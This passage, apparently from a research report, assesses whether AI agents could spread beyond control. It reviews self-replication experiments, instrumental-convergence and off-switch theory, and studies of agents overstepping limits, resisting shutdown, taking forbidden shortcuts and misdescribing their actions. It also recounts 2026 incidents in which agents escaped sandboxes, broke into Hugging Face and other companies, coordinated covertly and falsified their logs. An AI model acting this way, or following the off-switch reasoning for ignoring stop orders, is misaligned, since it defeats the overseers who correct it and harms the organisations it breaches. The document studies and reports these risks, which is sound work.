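For defended networks, there is better evidence on whether agents can break in than on whether they can copy themselves. Guan and colleagues cite ARTEMIS, an AI system that outperformed nine of ten professional security testers on a live company network. It relied on large closed models and did not copy itself. They also cite a 2025 assessment of 17 models, none of which carried out a complete attack against state-of-the-art defences. Models tested since then are more capable, so that result is a poor guide to the best models available at the end of 2026. Guan and colleagues' own worm would have been fairly easy to detect, because it contacted other machines in unusual ways and repeatedly used the same passwords. But they deliberately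 left out anything that would help it hide, so this doesn't show how easy a criminal's version would be to detect.

Much less is known about whether agents can pay for their own computing. RepliBench tested parts of this, such as opening accounts and asking simulated people for money, and no model got past the identity check. Raizada and colleagues left money out because it was too complicated to simulate. Palisade's agents and the worm used chips already in the target machines. Guan and colleagues argue that stolen computing makes each new infection free for the attacker, but this holds only while the agent can keep finding and using machines with suitable chips, and the researchers had provided five of these in a network of 33. None of these experiments tested whether an agent that ran out of machines to infect could pay for rented servers for any length of time.

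The remaining gap is how long copies can last. The Fudan runs ended within two hours and Palisade's four-country chain within three, while the worm ran for a week. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes a test that comes closer to the problem, in which an automated process regularly shuts down some of the services the agent has deployed to free up resources. But that process doesn't look for the agent or learn from what it finds, so even an agent that survived it indefinitely might not last long against a security team.

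Guan and colleagues designed their copies to retake machines that someone has cleaned, but the week-long runs did not test this. So far, researchers have measured how often agents succeed in making copies when nobody is trying to remove the copies.

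## Would an agent extend its reach without being told to?

The agents in those experiments copied themselves because researchers had told them to. Their success rates measure whether agents can spread, not whether they would try to without being told. An agent that can spread but never tries to on its own is dangerous only if a person launches it for that purpose. Since 2008, theorists have argued that capable agents would try to gain resources and avoid shutdown whatever their goals. More recent tests examine whether models take access that nobody gave them and whether they stop when asked. Most models in these tests overstep less often than a simple reading of the theory would suggest, and when they do, it is usually to finish the work they were given.

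### Why many goals might favour wider access

Instrumental convergence is the idea that agents with very different final goals would have reason to pursue the same intermediate ones. In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that rational agents would converge on sub-goals such as self-preservation because these make them more likely to achieve whatever else they want (summarised in Migliarini et al., 2026, *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*). The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the standard statement of the idea in 2012, writing that some means would improve an agent's chances of achieving its goal "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations" (quoted in Thorstad, 2026, *Revisiting the shutdown problem*).

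These means include staying in operation, keeping one's current goals and acquiring resources. *Institutional AI* (2026) gives the example of an agent that only calculates digits of pi. It has reason to want more computers, since they would produce more digits, and to remove anything that might stop it. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, notes that most of these intermediate goals amount to seeking power, because each increases an agent's ability to get what it wants.

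The furniture shop's server agent could be in the same position. Its job is to keep the shop online. Even without a fear of death, it could have a reason to put a second copy of itself on a server outside the shop's account, because that copy could restart everything if the first one failed.

But even if a means is useful for one goal, an agent may not be likely to pursue it. Thorstad points out that an agent may have many goals at once. If the shop's agent has also learned to respect its operator's wishes, making an unauthorised copy would serve one goal and defeat another. Whether it makes the copy then depends on how much weight it gives each goal, which the convergence thesis doesn't specify.

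Thorstad also argues that an existential catastrophe would set back a wide range of goals, so most agents would have a reason to avoid causing one. This is a good objection to the claim he is examining, that agents would resist shutdown even when their actions would end in such a catastrophe. But it does little to answer the more modest worry that an agent would copy itself to a rented server, because the copy would harm almost nothing the agent might value.

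The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow tested the thesis with decision theory in *Instrumental Divergence*. He supposed that an agent's desires were picked at random and asked which choices would then tend to be rational. He found a bias towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve the agent's present desires and leave more options open later. He found no bias towards the other items on Bostrom's list, and concluded that the thesis gives at best weak support to predictions of catastrophe.

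### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Alexander Turner and colleagues gave the idea a mathematical form in 2021. As a simplified example, suppose an agent can end up in any of ten states. In one it is switched off, and it can reach the other nine only by staying on. If its goal is picked at random, each state is equally likely to be the one it values most, so it would choose to be switched off one time in ten. If staying on led to 99 states instead of nine, it would choose shutdown one time in a hundred. Turner and colleagues proved more generally that, given certain symmetries in the environment, most possible goals favour actions that keep more options open.

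"Most possible goals" includes every goal anyone could write down, and developers don't pick goals at random. In 2023, Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar tried to bring the result closer to trained agents. They assumed that training settles how an agent behaves only in situations it has met, and that the agent is equally likely to have learned any set of rewards consistent with that training. They considered a new situation in which the agent can shut itself down. In any set of rewards that favours shutting down, the reward for being off can be swapped with the reward for some state the agent can keep returning to. The new set fits the training just as well, but a sufficiently patient agent would stay on. If there are many such states, only a small minority of the sets consistent with training favour shutdown.

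Thorstad rejects the assumption that all these sets are equally likely. He argues that a model that has learned that stealing is wrong will not steal an unattended albino snake merely because its training never mentioned albino snakes. This is a good objection, because current models do carry lessons into new situations, but it leaves open which lessons they carry. If training constantly rewards finishing tasks and rarely includes an order to stop, persistence might carry over better than obedience. Thorstad accepts that it may be worth including more shutdown requests in training, but says the theorem does not show this.

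Elliott Thornley, a philosopher at the National University of Singapore, proved a theorem about agents with a shutdown button. It assumes that the agent's preferences are consistent in several standard ways, and that the agent cares only about the consequences of tampering with the button, not about the tampering itself. Under these assumptions, the agent will reliably try to stop anyone from pressing the button if it expects to do better with the button unpressed, and will press the button itself if it expects to do worse.

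Thorstad replies that the theorem leaves out the case where a person asks the agent to stop. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat what it finds in the street but drops it when told to. An agent might generally prefer to keep running but prefer to stop once asked, either because it cares about people's wishes or because it takes the request as a sign that something is wrong.

### The off-switch game

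Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and two colleagues modelled the second of these reasons in a 2017 paper, *The Off-Switch Game*. In their model, the agent's goal is to satisfy its human supervisor's preferences, but it is uncertain what they are. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the agent off.

Suppose the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1. Switching off is worth 0. If the agent acts at once, the expected value is

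0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7.

If it waits, and the human always decides correctly, the good action goes ahead and the harmful one does not:

0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9.

The agent therefore gains 2 by leaving the off switch alone. Now suppose the human makes the wrong decision at rate *e*, blocking good actions and approving harmful ones equally often. Waiting is then worth

0.9 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.1 × e × 20 = 9 − 11e.

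This falls below 7 once *e* exceeds 2/11, or about 18%. An agent that cares only about the human's interests would then do better to disable the switch and act.

The threshold also applies to an agent that has just received a stop order. The order is evidence that the action is harmful, but weaker evidence if the human often makes mistakes.

| Human's error rate | Value of waiting | Chance that the action is harmful, given a stop order | Value of acting despite the order |
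|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9.0 | 100% | −20 |
| 5% | 8.5 | 68% | −10.4 |
| 10% | 7.9 | 50% | −5 |
| 18.2% | 7.0 | 33% | 0 |
| 30% | 5.7 | 21% | +3.8 |

If the overseer misjudges 10% of actions, a stop order raises the agent's estimate of the chance of harm from 10% to 50%, which gives the agent good reason to obey. If the overseer misjudges 30%, the order raises that estimate only to 21%, and the agent expects to do more good by ignoring the order.

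A more confident agent has less reason to wait. If it puts the chance of harm at 1% instead of 10%, acting is better than waiting once the human errs more than 2% of the time. A larger possible loss gives the agent more reason to wait. With the same 1% chance of a loss of 500 instead of 20, waiting is better until the human's error rate reaches about 34%.

The result depends on the agent pursuing the human's interests. A stop order is evidence about those interests, so it is no use to an agent that aims only to finish its task. Nobody has shown that language models have goals of the kind the game requires.

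Thornley's remedy is to train agents to have no preference about how long they run. Thorstad objects that this makes them less useful. In his example, such an agent chooses at random between a two-step run and a five-step run, no matter how much more it could achieve in the longer one.

### When the rules drop out of the record

On a long job, the record that the harness sends to the model becomes too long for the model to take in, so the harness replaces the older part with a summary. A summary of what is done and what remains can seem complete even if it omits the list of things the agent must not do.

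Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Boundary*, tested what happens when an agent loses that list. They gave five models ordinary jobs in simulated workplaces, such as sorting mail or preparing a software release. In every run, the agent had a permitted way to do its job. The researchers varied whether the summary left out the prohibitions, whether a forbidden action was technically available, and whether the job was urgent. A run counted as overstepping only if the agent took a forbidden action and the action had an effect outside the agent.

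| Prohibitions in the agent's record | Forbidden action available | Runs that overstepped |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | No | 0% |
| Complete | Yes | 9.3% |
| Missing | No | 0% |
| Missing | Yes | 55% |

The two zeros follow from the definition, since an agent cannot complete an action that isn't available. The informative comparison is between 9.3% and 55%. Urgency mattered less, raising the rate from 49% to 61% when the prohibitions were missing and the forbidden action was available, though one of the five models overstepped slightly less often under pressure.

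The researchers then tried ten other work settings under the riskiest combination of all three conditions. Agents overstepped in 62% of 250 runs, with rates from 30% to 92% depending on the model. When the researchers restored the full instructions and changed nothing else, agents did not overstep in any of 250 runs. In four of the settings, agents never overstepped when the summary kept the prohibitions, but did so in 87% of runs when it omitted them.

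In one job, the operator told the agent to plan how to restore an earlier version of a program but not to carry out the plan, and to wait for the person in charge if a check failed. When the check failed, an agent whose summary kept these instructions asked for approval, while one whose summary mentioned only the goal and the available version changed the live system.

Several of the forbidden actions would have widened someone's access. Agents opened a shared emergency route into a cloud system in 88% of runs in one setting and granted a privileged role in 20% of runs in another.

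Ying and colleagues call all of this loss of control, although the agents that took a serious step without asking could see no rule requiring them to ask. More cautious models did ask, including one that requested approval before suspending five accounts even though its summary no longer required this. For the operator, an unapproved suspension has the same effect whether the agent forgot the rule or ignored it.

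The experiment also gives a reason to prefer enforced limits to written ones. If the shop's cloud provider withholds permission to delete disks, the agent cannot delete them even if a summary drops the instruction not to.

### When the permitted route is blocked

In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) tested how often agents knowingly take a forbidden shortcut. They gave ten models seven routine computing jobs, each with an approved procedure and a tempting shortcut. In one, an agent short of cloud credits could take another team's without approval. In another, an agent submitting a job could use a higher-privilege account it hadn't been assigned. In others, the agent could interfere with the controls that would shut down its machine.

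Agents took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of these cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it. The total overstates disobedience a little, because some versions of each task allowed the shortcut. About 18 of the 86 cases were permitted, judging from the reported differences between versions.

When the researchers blocked the approved procedure, so that only the shortcut would finish the job, agents took the shortcut in 17.6% of runs (37 of 210), up from 1.9% (4 of 210). Telling the agent that success was critical didn't increase the rate further, and neither did describing the stakes as existential. Agents almost never took the shortcut when it was allowed but useless, which suggests that they were not simply trying every available option.

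An audit confirmed that in 83 of the 86 cases the agent took a shortcut to complete the task, and in 74 of those, it had tried the approved route first. Some agents then misdescribed what they had done, including one that called an unauthorised transfer of credits "finance-approved". In the version of that task where the approved route was blocked, GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the job unfinished.

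In a small follow-up with the Gemini models, agents took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs when the approved route was blocked. A reminder of the policy reduced this to 4 of 18, and so did giving the agent an approved way to report that it was stuck.

### Copying without an order to copy

There is less evidence on whether agents copy themselves without being asked. Air and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues in which more than half of the models tested tried to copy themselves under operational pressure. The agents had access to a Kubernetes cluster, a group of machines managed by software that starts and stops copies of programs.

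The result shows that agents may copy themselves when copying helps with their work. It is weaker evidence that they would try to escape, because starting another copy of a program is a routine way to handle a heavy load on such a cluster, and the copies stay on machines that the operator controls. "More than half" is also a share of models, so it doesn't measure how often each one tried. Still, an agent that treats its own copies as another resource could do the same on a cluster with weaker limits.

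Air and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Meinke and colleagues, in which leading models sometimes tried to copy their weights to outside servers after learning that they would be replaced. This behavior looks more like self-preservation. But Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues classify the study as a stress test with strong nudging, which showed models' capabilities more than their tendencies.

### Stopping when asked

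*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent test of shutdown requests, with seven models and 63,000 trials. It asked agents to stop partway through three kinds of software work and gave them a way to check that the request was genuine. Agents failed to comply in 0.8% of trials on one set of tasks, 1.4% on recorded sessions with real developers, and 3.6% on a set of command-line tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 failed to comply in at most 0.3% of trials on each of the three.

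The table shows results for the command-line tasks. The third column comes from smaller tests in which agents could not check who sent the request. The last column shows how often agents obeyed a false stop order that researchers hid in a file or database result.

| Model | Did not comply, check available | Did not comply, no check | Obeyed a false order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
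| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

An agent that can't verify who sent a stop order isn't always wrong to ignore it, because an attacker could have written it. Gemini 3.1 Pro was easy to stop, which meant that almost anyone could have stopped it. A reliable way to verify the sender removes much of this dilemma, and most models complied more often when they had one.

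Checking that a request was genuine didn't remove the problem entirely. In the developer sessions, about 61% of the failures came after the agent had done so. Some of these may be clerical errors, since in 18.5% of all failures in those sessions the agent agreed to stop but chose the option for postponing. Other agents kept working to finish first. Kimi treated a warning about its budget as a reason to hurry and wrote that it needed to "quickly apply the fix before running out of budget".

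Biyani and colleagues measured only how agents respond to a request, so an agent that had persuaded its operator never to send one would have received a perfect score.

### The ape-language comparison

In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield and colleagues (2025) argue that research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that conflict with people's, has the same weaknesses as 1970s attempts to teach language to chimpanzees and other apes. Some of the ape researchers announced striking successes that later turned out to rest on generous interpretation. Summerfield and colleagues criticise AI researchers for attributing human traits too readily, relying on anecdotes, and lacking a clear theory of what they are testing. Their examples include tests of power-seeking and shutdown resistance.

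One well-known shutdown test shows why the criticism matters. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues found that three of thirteen models kept working past an announced shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs, according to Thorstad. A plain instruction to comply reduced the rate to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. An instruction that gave shutdown priority over everything else lowered Grok 4's rate to 2%. A team at Google DeepMind then gave three leading models an even clearer request, and the resistance disappeared. Much of what looked like a will to survive was probably confusion about which instruction took priority. Such confusion is still a safety problem because real operators also give unclear instructions.

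Tests can also make a model look safer than it is. In Anthropic's 2025 study of agentic misalignment, a model misbehaved more when it stated that the situation was real than when it stated that it was being tested.

Later researchers have avoided several of the problems that Summerfield and colleagues raised. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues used mundane tasks without a fictional role, changed one factor at a time, and scored agents by what they did to the system instead of what they wrote. They found clear signs that the model suspected a test in only 11 of 1,680 transcripts. A model can suspect a test without writing that it does, so the true number may be higher.

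Biyani and colleagues asked two other models to estimate how likely each transcript was to come from a test. Transcripts built from standard benchmarks scored 0.95 or more out of 1. Those built from real developer sessions averaged 0.79, close to the 0.81 that the same models gave transcripts of genuine use. This makes the shutdown results from the developer sessions harder to dismiss as a reaction to being tested.

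Some current work remains closer to the older style. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) searched simulated workplaces for serious failures and published the clearest cases. They say this makes their rates unreliable for ranking models. Such a search can show that a behaviour exists but not how common it is. Developers can still use it to find faults before customers do.

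### Surviving, or finishing the job

An agent might ignore a stop order because its goal was to survive for its own sake or because its goal was to finish its task. An agent with the survival goal would resist even if it had no work left, and would resist harder if it were about to be replaced. An agent trying to finish its task would stop resisting once somebody cancelled the task, and would cause the most trouble when the permitted way to finish was blocked.

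Most of the evidence fits the second description:

- In all three sets of tasks that Biyani and colleagues used, agents complied most often when the message told them that the task had been cancelled.
- The Google DeepMind team told models that they were to be wiped and replaced by a more capable system, and the models stopped resisting, as Thorstad reports.
- In the tests by Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues, a blocked route produced far more shortcuts than any talk of high stakes.
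- Anthropic's assessment of four real incidents, in which its models entered other organisations' systems, found "recklessness" in pursuit of the assigned task and no goals beyond it.

All of this evidence has weaknesses. Anthropic was assessing its own models. The reasons agents give for continuing may not be the real ones, and on one set of tasks about half of the agents that failed to stop gave no reason. The models that tried to copy their weights in 2024, and the one that threatened to expose a supervisor's affair in Anthropic's 2025 simulation, do appear to have been protecting themselves, but researchers had built those scenarios around a threat of replacement.

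In a few cases, agents overruled the people in charge because they disagreed with them, rather than to save themselves or finish the job. Lynch and colleagues placed each model in a simulated research project that its character had already objected to on ethical grounds. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the work in 19 of 20 runs and hid the interference in 11 of those 19. Most other models also interfered in some runs, but almost always told the team.

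These findings don't refute instrumental convergence, which requires only that staying on and gaining access be useful for other ends, not that an agent value survival for its own sake. An agent that takes another team's credits to complete a task is a small example of what the theory predicts. The experiments don't show an agent gathering power early because it might be useful later. Biyani and colleagues note that their tests cover only goals written into the agent's instructions, and that an agent with harmful goals acquired in training might resist more.

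If agents overstep mainly to finish their work, operators can reduce this considerably by making instructions clear, keeping prohibitions in the record and giving agents an approved way to report that they are stuck. But many useful jobs have no end. The furniture shop's agent is supposed to keep the shop online indefinitely, so it will always have work left to do.

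## What happened in 2026 when agents reached systems they were not given

AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 after OpenAI unintentionally gave many of them test exercises that had no solution. The break-in is the best-documented case of agents extending their reach without being instructed to. OpenAI, Hugging Face and a small team of outside investigators have all published accounts of it. Several other cases came to light that summer and autumn, and together these cases make up most of the real-world evidence on whether a spreading agent could become impossible to stop.

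### A test that some agents could not pass

The test was ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must use a known flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. OpenAI ran it without the filters that normally block dangerous hacking, to measure the most its models could do. The benchmark's designers estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs cannot be broken in the intended way.

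That estimate appears in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Two of the investigators work for METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, and the third works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They found that about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

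On 7 July OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. Agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat. On 8 July some of them discovered they could leave messages for each other on an internal server that supplied all the agents with software. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there. One agent gave assignments to hundreds of others, and some agents risked ruining their own tasks to gather information for the rest.

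Within hours the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task, but they believed that a scorer would read the record of their actions and disqualify any agent that had not used the intended flaw. OpenAI ran no such check, so according to Wijk and colleagues the agents could have submitted the calculated flags and received full marks. Instead, they broke into Hugging Face to try to learn how the scoring worked.

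Hugging Face inferred a slightly different motive, which was to steal the solutions. Wijk and colleagues are probably right that the scorer mattered more, because they could read the agents' reasoning, while Hugging Face could see only what the agents did. Many of the agents were also already confident that their tasks had no solution to steal.

### What the agents reached

Containment failed because software that OpenAI let the agents use had previously unknown flaws. About 700 agents then joined the attack, starting with login details that Hugging Face users had left exposed on the internet and then collecting more from inside the company. OpenAI found that they ran commands on 41 of the machines that process users' datasets, gained the equivalent of administrator rights over a whole cluster of servers, and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from one machine to administrative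 control across several clusters in under 13 hours.

The agents did much less harm than their access would have allowed. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces part of Hugging Face's detailed timeline, which lists five customer datasets as the only customer content the agents opened. All five were apparently connected with this kind of test. An agent also proposed a change to the company's private source code, but nobody merged it. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no sign of tampering with the public models that its users download. Such tampering could have spread the attack to every organisation that installed an altered model. The limited harm was in a sense lucky, because the agents had broad access to several internal systems for a weekend and happened to be looking for something of little value.

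### When it started, and who noticed

Published accounts put the start of the incident on 8, 9 or 11 July because they count from different events. The escape began on 8 July, when the agents reached the internet, and the intrusion began on 11 July, when they entered Hugging Face's production systems. The 9 July date comes from the first action recovered in Hugging Face's records, which Dubach notes took place at 02:28 UTC. The agents were still on their way to Hugging Face at that point.

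Agents in OpenAI's research environment had been getting out since the spring, however, and OpenAI's staff saw some of it.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 13 May | Agents in training runs find notes that other agents have left on the shared software server |
| 26 May | Agents use the server to reach the internet, and an OpenAI team notices some disallowed access |
| 26 June | Agents gain administrator rights on the server |
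| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; staff trace it to ExploitGym and let the test continue |
| 4–6 July | The server crashes under the agents' traffic; OpenAI takes it offline and starts a clean one |
| 8 July | Agents set up a new message board and reach the internet again |
| 11 July | Agents enter Hugging Face's production systems |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts them off |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was behind it |
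| 19 July | An alert at OpenAI leads staff to investigate activity on its own systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its agents attacked Hugging Face |

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first, through a monitoring system that uses language models to sort security alerts. The attack ran over a weekend, and the company has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day. When its staff tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions with commercial AI models, the providers' safety filters blocked the requests as if they came from an attacker, so the staff switched to an open-weight model on their own hardware. Such filters hindered only Hugging Face in this case, because OpenAI had turned them off for the attackers.

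On 17 July, OpenAI wrote to Hugging Face as an ordinary customer worried about its own data. Three days later, it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that two of them had already been cancelled in response to the attack. From this, OpenAI realised that it might be the attacker, a detail the programmer Willison (2026) highlights in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*.

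OpenAI took 11 days to detect the July escape counting from 8 July, or 54 days counting from the internet access of 26 May. Neither number describes the failure well, because the company missed some warnings and failed to act on others, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). On 27 June responders understood that agents were using the server as a message board and a way into the network, but still advised that nobody needed to stop the test. After the crash, incident response leaders did not realise how much the messages mattered. More alarms would not have helped much if the people receiving them thought the behaviour was tolerable.

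### How it ended

Most of the attack stopped before anyone at OpenAI knew about it. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents shut down at once, including all eleven that the investigators identified as the main coordinators. Wijk and colleagues do not know why, but they think an outside process probably ended the runs, since the agents had not discussed running out of budget together. On 13 July, about two and a half days after the first agents got in, Hugging Face locked out the rest. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How an OpenAI Agent Breached Hugging Face* describes the agent switching to another route and rebuilding its access whenever defenders closed one.

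The activity inside OpenAI continued. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found keys and code that the earlier agents had left on the software server. They used these to make themselves administrators again, and then gained control of a cluster of OpenAI's research machines in the cloud. This activity set off the alarm. In the first hours of 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, and they disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages.

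By 23 July OpenAI believed it had shut down everything running on the family of models involved, but it later identified one more version, which it shut down on 29 July. OpenAI had missed this version even though no agent had hidden it and the company was searching its own machines for its own software.

### Cases at Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review its own cybersecurity tests. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude breached three companies during security tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic checked 141,006 runs in which a model could have reached the internet. In six of them, models had got into the systems of outside organisations. SC Media's *Anthropic Claude models compromised 3 companies during testing* reports that the six runs affected three organisations, with four affecting the same one. The test environment should have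 been sealed off, but someone had misconfigured it.

Anthropic started its review on 23 July, had found all three incidents in which Claude models breached organisations by the next day, and told the organisations on 27 July, according to Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*. The earliest incident dated from April. The models had treated the organisations' systems as part of a simulation. Two of the three organisations had not noticed the intrusion, according to State of AI's *Anthropic Says Claude Models Breached Three Organizations During Cybersecurity Tests* (2026). The intrusions might have stayed secret if Hugging Face had not caught OpenAI's agents.

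In the last week of July, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs during the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whose results appeared earlier. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute deliberately gave the agents internet access and disabled some of their safety filters. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

In the most serious sequence, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It pressured the code's reviewers, altered earlier records after someone questioned it, and considered continuing under another identity, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Took 19 Unauthorised Actions During UK Cyber Tests*. The project's maintainer rejected the code, as Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports. The activity began on 25 July, but AISI noticed unusual data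 transfers on 28 July and contained the incident in about an hour.

It is not entirely clear what these agents had been told not to do. The law firm Pinsent Masons quotes the institute as saying that nobody had "explicitly told" them what was off limits on the internet, but OpenAI said its model's two actions broke the instructions in the test prompt. If both are accurate, the prompt must have prohibited some uses of the internet but not most of what Mythos 5 did.

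The table also includes the September case at OpenAI described earlier, in which a model in training reached the live internet.

| Case | Access granted | Access gained | Copy left running | Time to detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, July | A sandbox with a software server and no open internet | The internet, parts of Hugging Face's production systems and, later, OpenAI's own research machines | None reported, but keys and messages remained | At most two and a half days at Hugging Face; 11 days at OpenAI |
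| Anthropic's tests, from April | A test environment that should have been sealed | Systems of three organisations | None reported | About three months for the earliest |
| AISI's tests, 25–28 July | The open internet, on purpose | None, as the attempts failed | None reported | Up to three days |
| OpenAI's training run, September | A training environment | The live internet | None reported | 15 minutes |

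The falling detection times in the last column are encouraging, but four cases are too few to establish a trend. After July, people were already looking for this behaviour, and OpenAI had built a monitor for it. The table also omits any cases that nobody has detected, and the Anthropic runs show that a case can go undetected for months even at a company with every reason to look for it.

Anthropic's and AISI's rates of agent misbehaviour are not directly comparable, because Anthropic counted only runs in which a model got into someone's system, while AISI counted attempts. Anthropic counted six in 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, and AISI counted ten in 122, or about one in twelve. By Anthropic's standard, AISI's figure would probably be zero out of 122, which is compatible with any true rate up to about 2.4%. The two organisations may have seen much the same behaviour.

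### What counts as an incident

Wider tallies vary even more. METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, broke out of tests or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience's rate of 11.3 incidents a day would produce 44 in four days. Such totals are useful for tracking one organisation's count over time if its method stays the same, but they are nearly useless for judging how dangerous the year was, because a faked test result counts the same as a break-in at another company.

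The November outages described earlier had ordinary technical causes and should not be counted among these incidents, though some people blamed a rogue AI. In the July case, there was solid evidence that agents were responsible. Hugging Face had about 17,600 recovered actions with timestamps, the stolen credentials matched those OpenAI found, and Hugging Face found the address of one of OpenAI's servers during its investigation. Nobody has offered similar evidence that an AI caused the November outages.

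Outages at large organisations were common long before AI agents existed, so an outage alone is weak evidence that an agent was involved. Blaming agents was an understandable mistake, since some had crashed a server at OpenAI in July.

### A warning shot, or badly configured tests?

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, gave her personal view on the blog Planned Obsolescence, calling the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". Dario Amodei and Stuart Russell also saw the July events as a sign of worse to come. AISI said it had never before seen risks from autonomy and deception appear so clearly in the real world without specific prompting.

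The less alarming explanation is that the models hacked systems because engineers told them to hack, switched off the safeguards and built tests that did not contain them. The SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* argues that the attacker's speed and autonomy were new but its methods were not, and recommends familiar remedies such as least privilege and short-lived credentials. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly describe the incidents as mainly a security story. AISI urged caution in interpreting its results because its own design choices had partly enabled the behaviour, according to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*.

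This reading fits Anthropic's cases best. A model that breaks into a real network during what it believes is a simulated hacking exercise is following its instructions but is mistaken about where it is. The remedy is to isolate the test environment properly and, perhaps, to train models to check whether a target is real before attacking it.

The explanation that software flaws were to blame fits OpenAI's case worst. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and joined in anyway because they thought it would help the group. Hugging Face's Adrien Carreira, who helped write its analysis, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously. That is fair, but the agent still entered systems it had not been given access to. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI concluded that the breach was as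 much a failure of alignment as of security, even though it had an obvious interest in blaming software flaws.

The importance of the missing safeguards is harder to judge. The filters would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions, as Wijk and colleagues say, and OpenAI points out that its customers do not use these settings. But developers switch the filters off to find out what a new model can do, and they will have to do so again for each more capable model. People who run open-weight models have no outside filter at all. Models will therefore often run without these safeguards, including during testing, when developers know least about them.

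Pinsent Masons reports that some commentators suspected the incidents were a publicity stunt to advertise how powerful the models were. This is implausible for the Hugging Face attack, because the victim reported the intrusion to the police and the public before anybody knew whose agents were responsible. It is harder to rule out for Anthropic, which found and disclosed its own incidents, but the company could have advertised its models in more flattering ways than by admitting to three break-ins.

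Cotra's phrase about the last warning is a forecast, and the September incident is already evidence against its most literal meaning. The sensible version is that later agents may hide better, and there is some support for this. Agents in the July attack put a great deal of effort into falsifying the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts that investigators examined contained faked entries. All the fakes they found were small trials meant to fool an automated scorer rather than a person, but such fakes can also mislead an investigator.

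That possibility affects how far anyone can trust the published account. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, which set the dates they could examine and could remove non-public information from their text. The two sides agreed on the questions, which did not include how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. Wijk's team had too many transcripts to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse most of them, although it was one of the two models involved in the attack. They warn that it tended to adopt the point of view of the agents in the transcripts. Any resulting bias probably made the agents look more reasonable than they were, and perhaps better organised.

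After Anthropic's disclosure, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler said that two announcements in nine days do not establish a pattern across the industry, but that the risk is no longer hypothetical. The cases since then have strengthened the claim about the risk more than the claim about a pattern. All four cases in the table come from cybersecurity tests or training, and none involved an agent doing a customer's ordinary work.

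### What the cases mean for an unstoppable agent

The argument that a spreading agent could become impossible to stop has five premises, and the events of 2026 bear on them very unevenly.

The premise about access is now hard to dispute. AISI gave its agents internet access, Anthropic's models had it through someone's mistake, and OpenAI's agents got it without being given it. Agents did not stay where people had put them, even at some of the best-funded AI laboratories in the world, which presumably have better security than an ordinary business.

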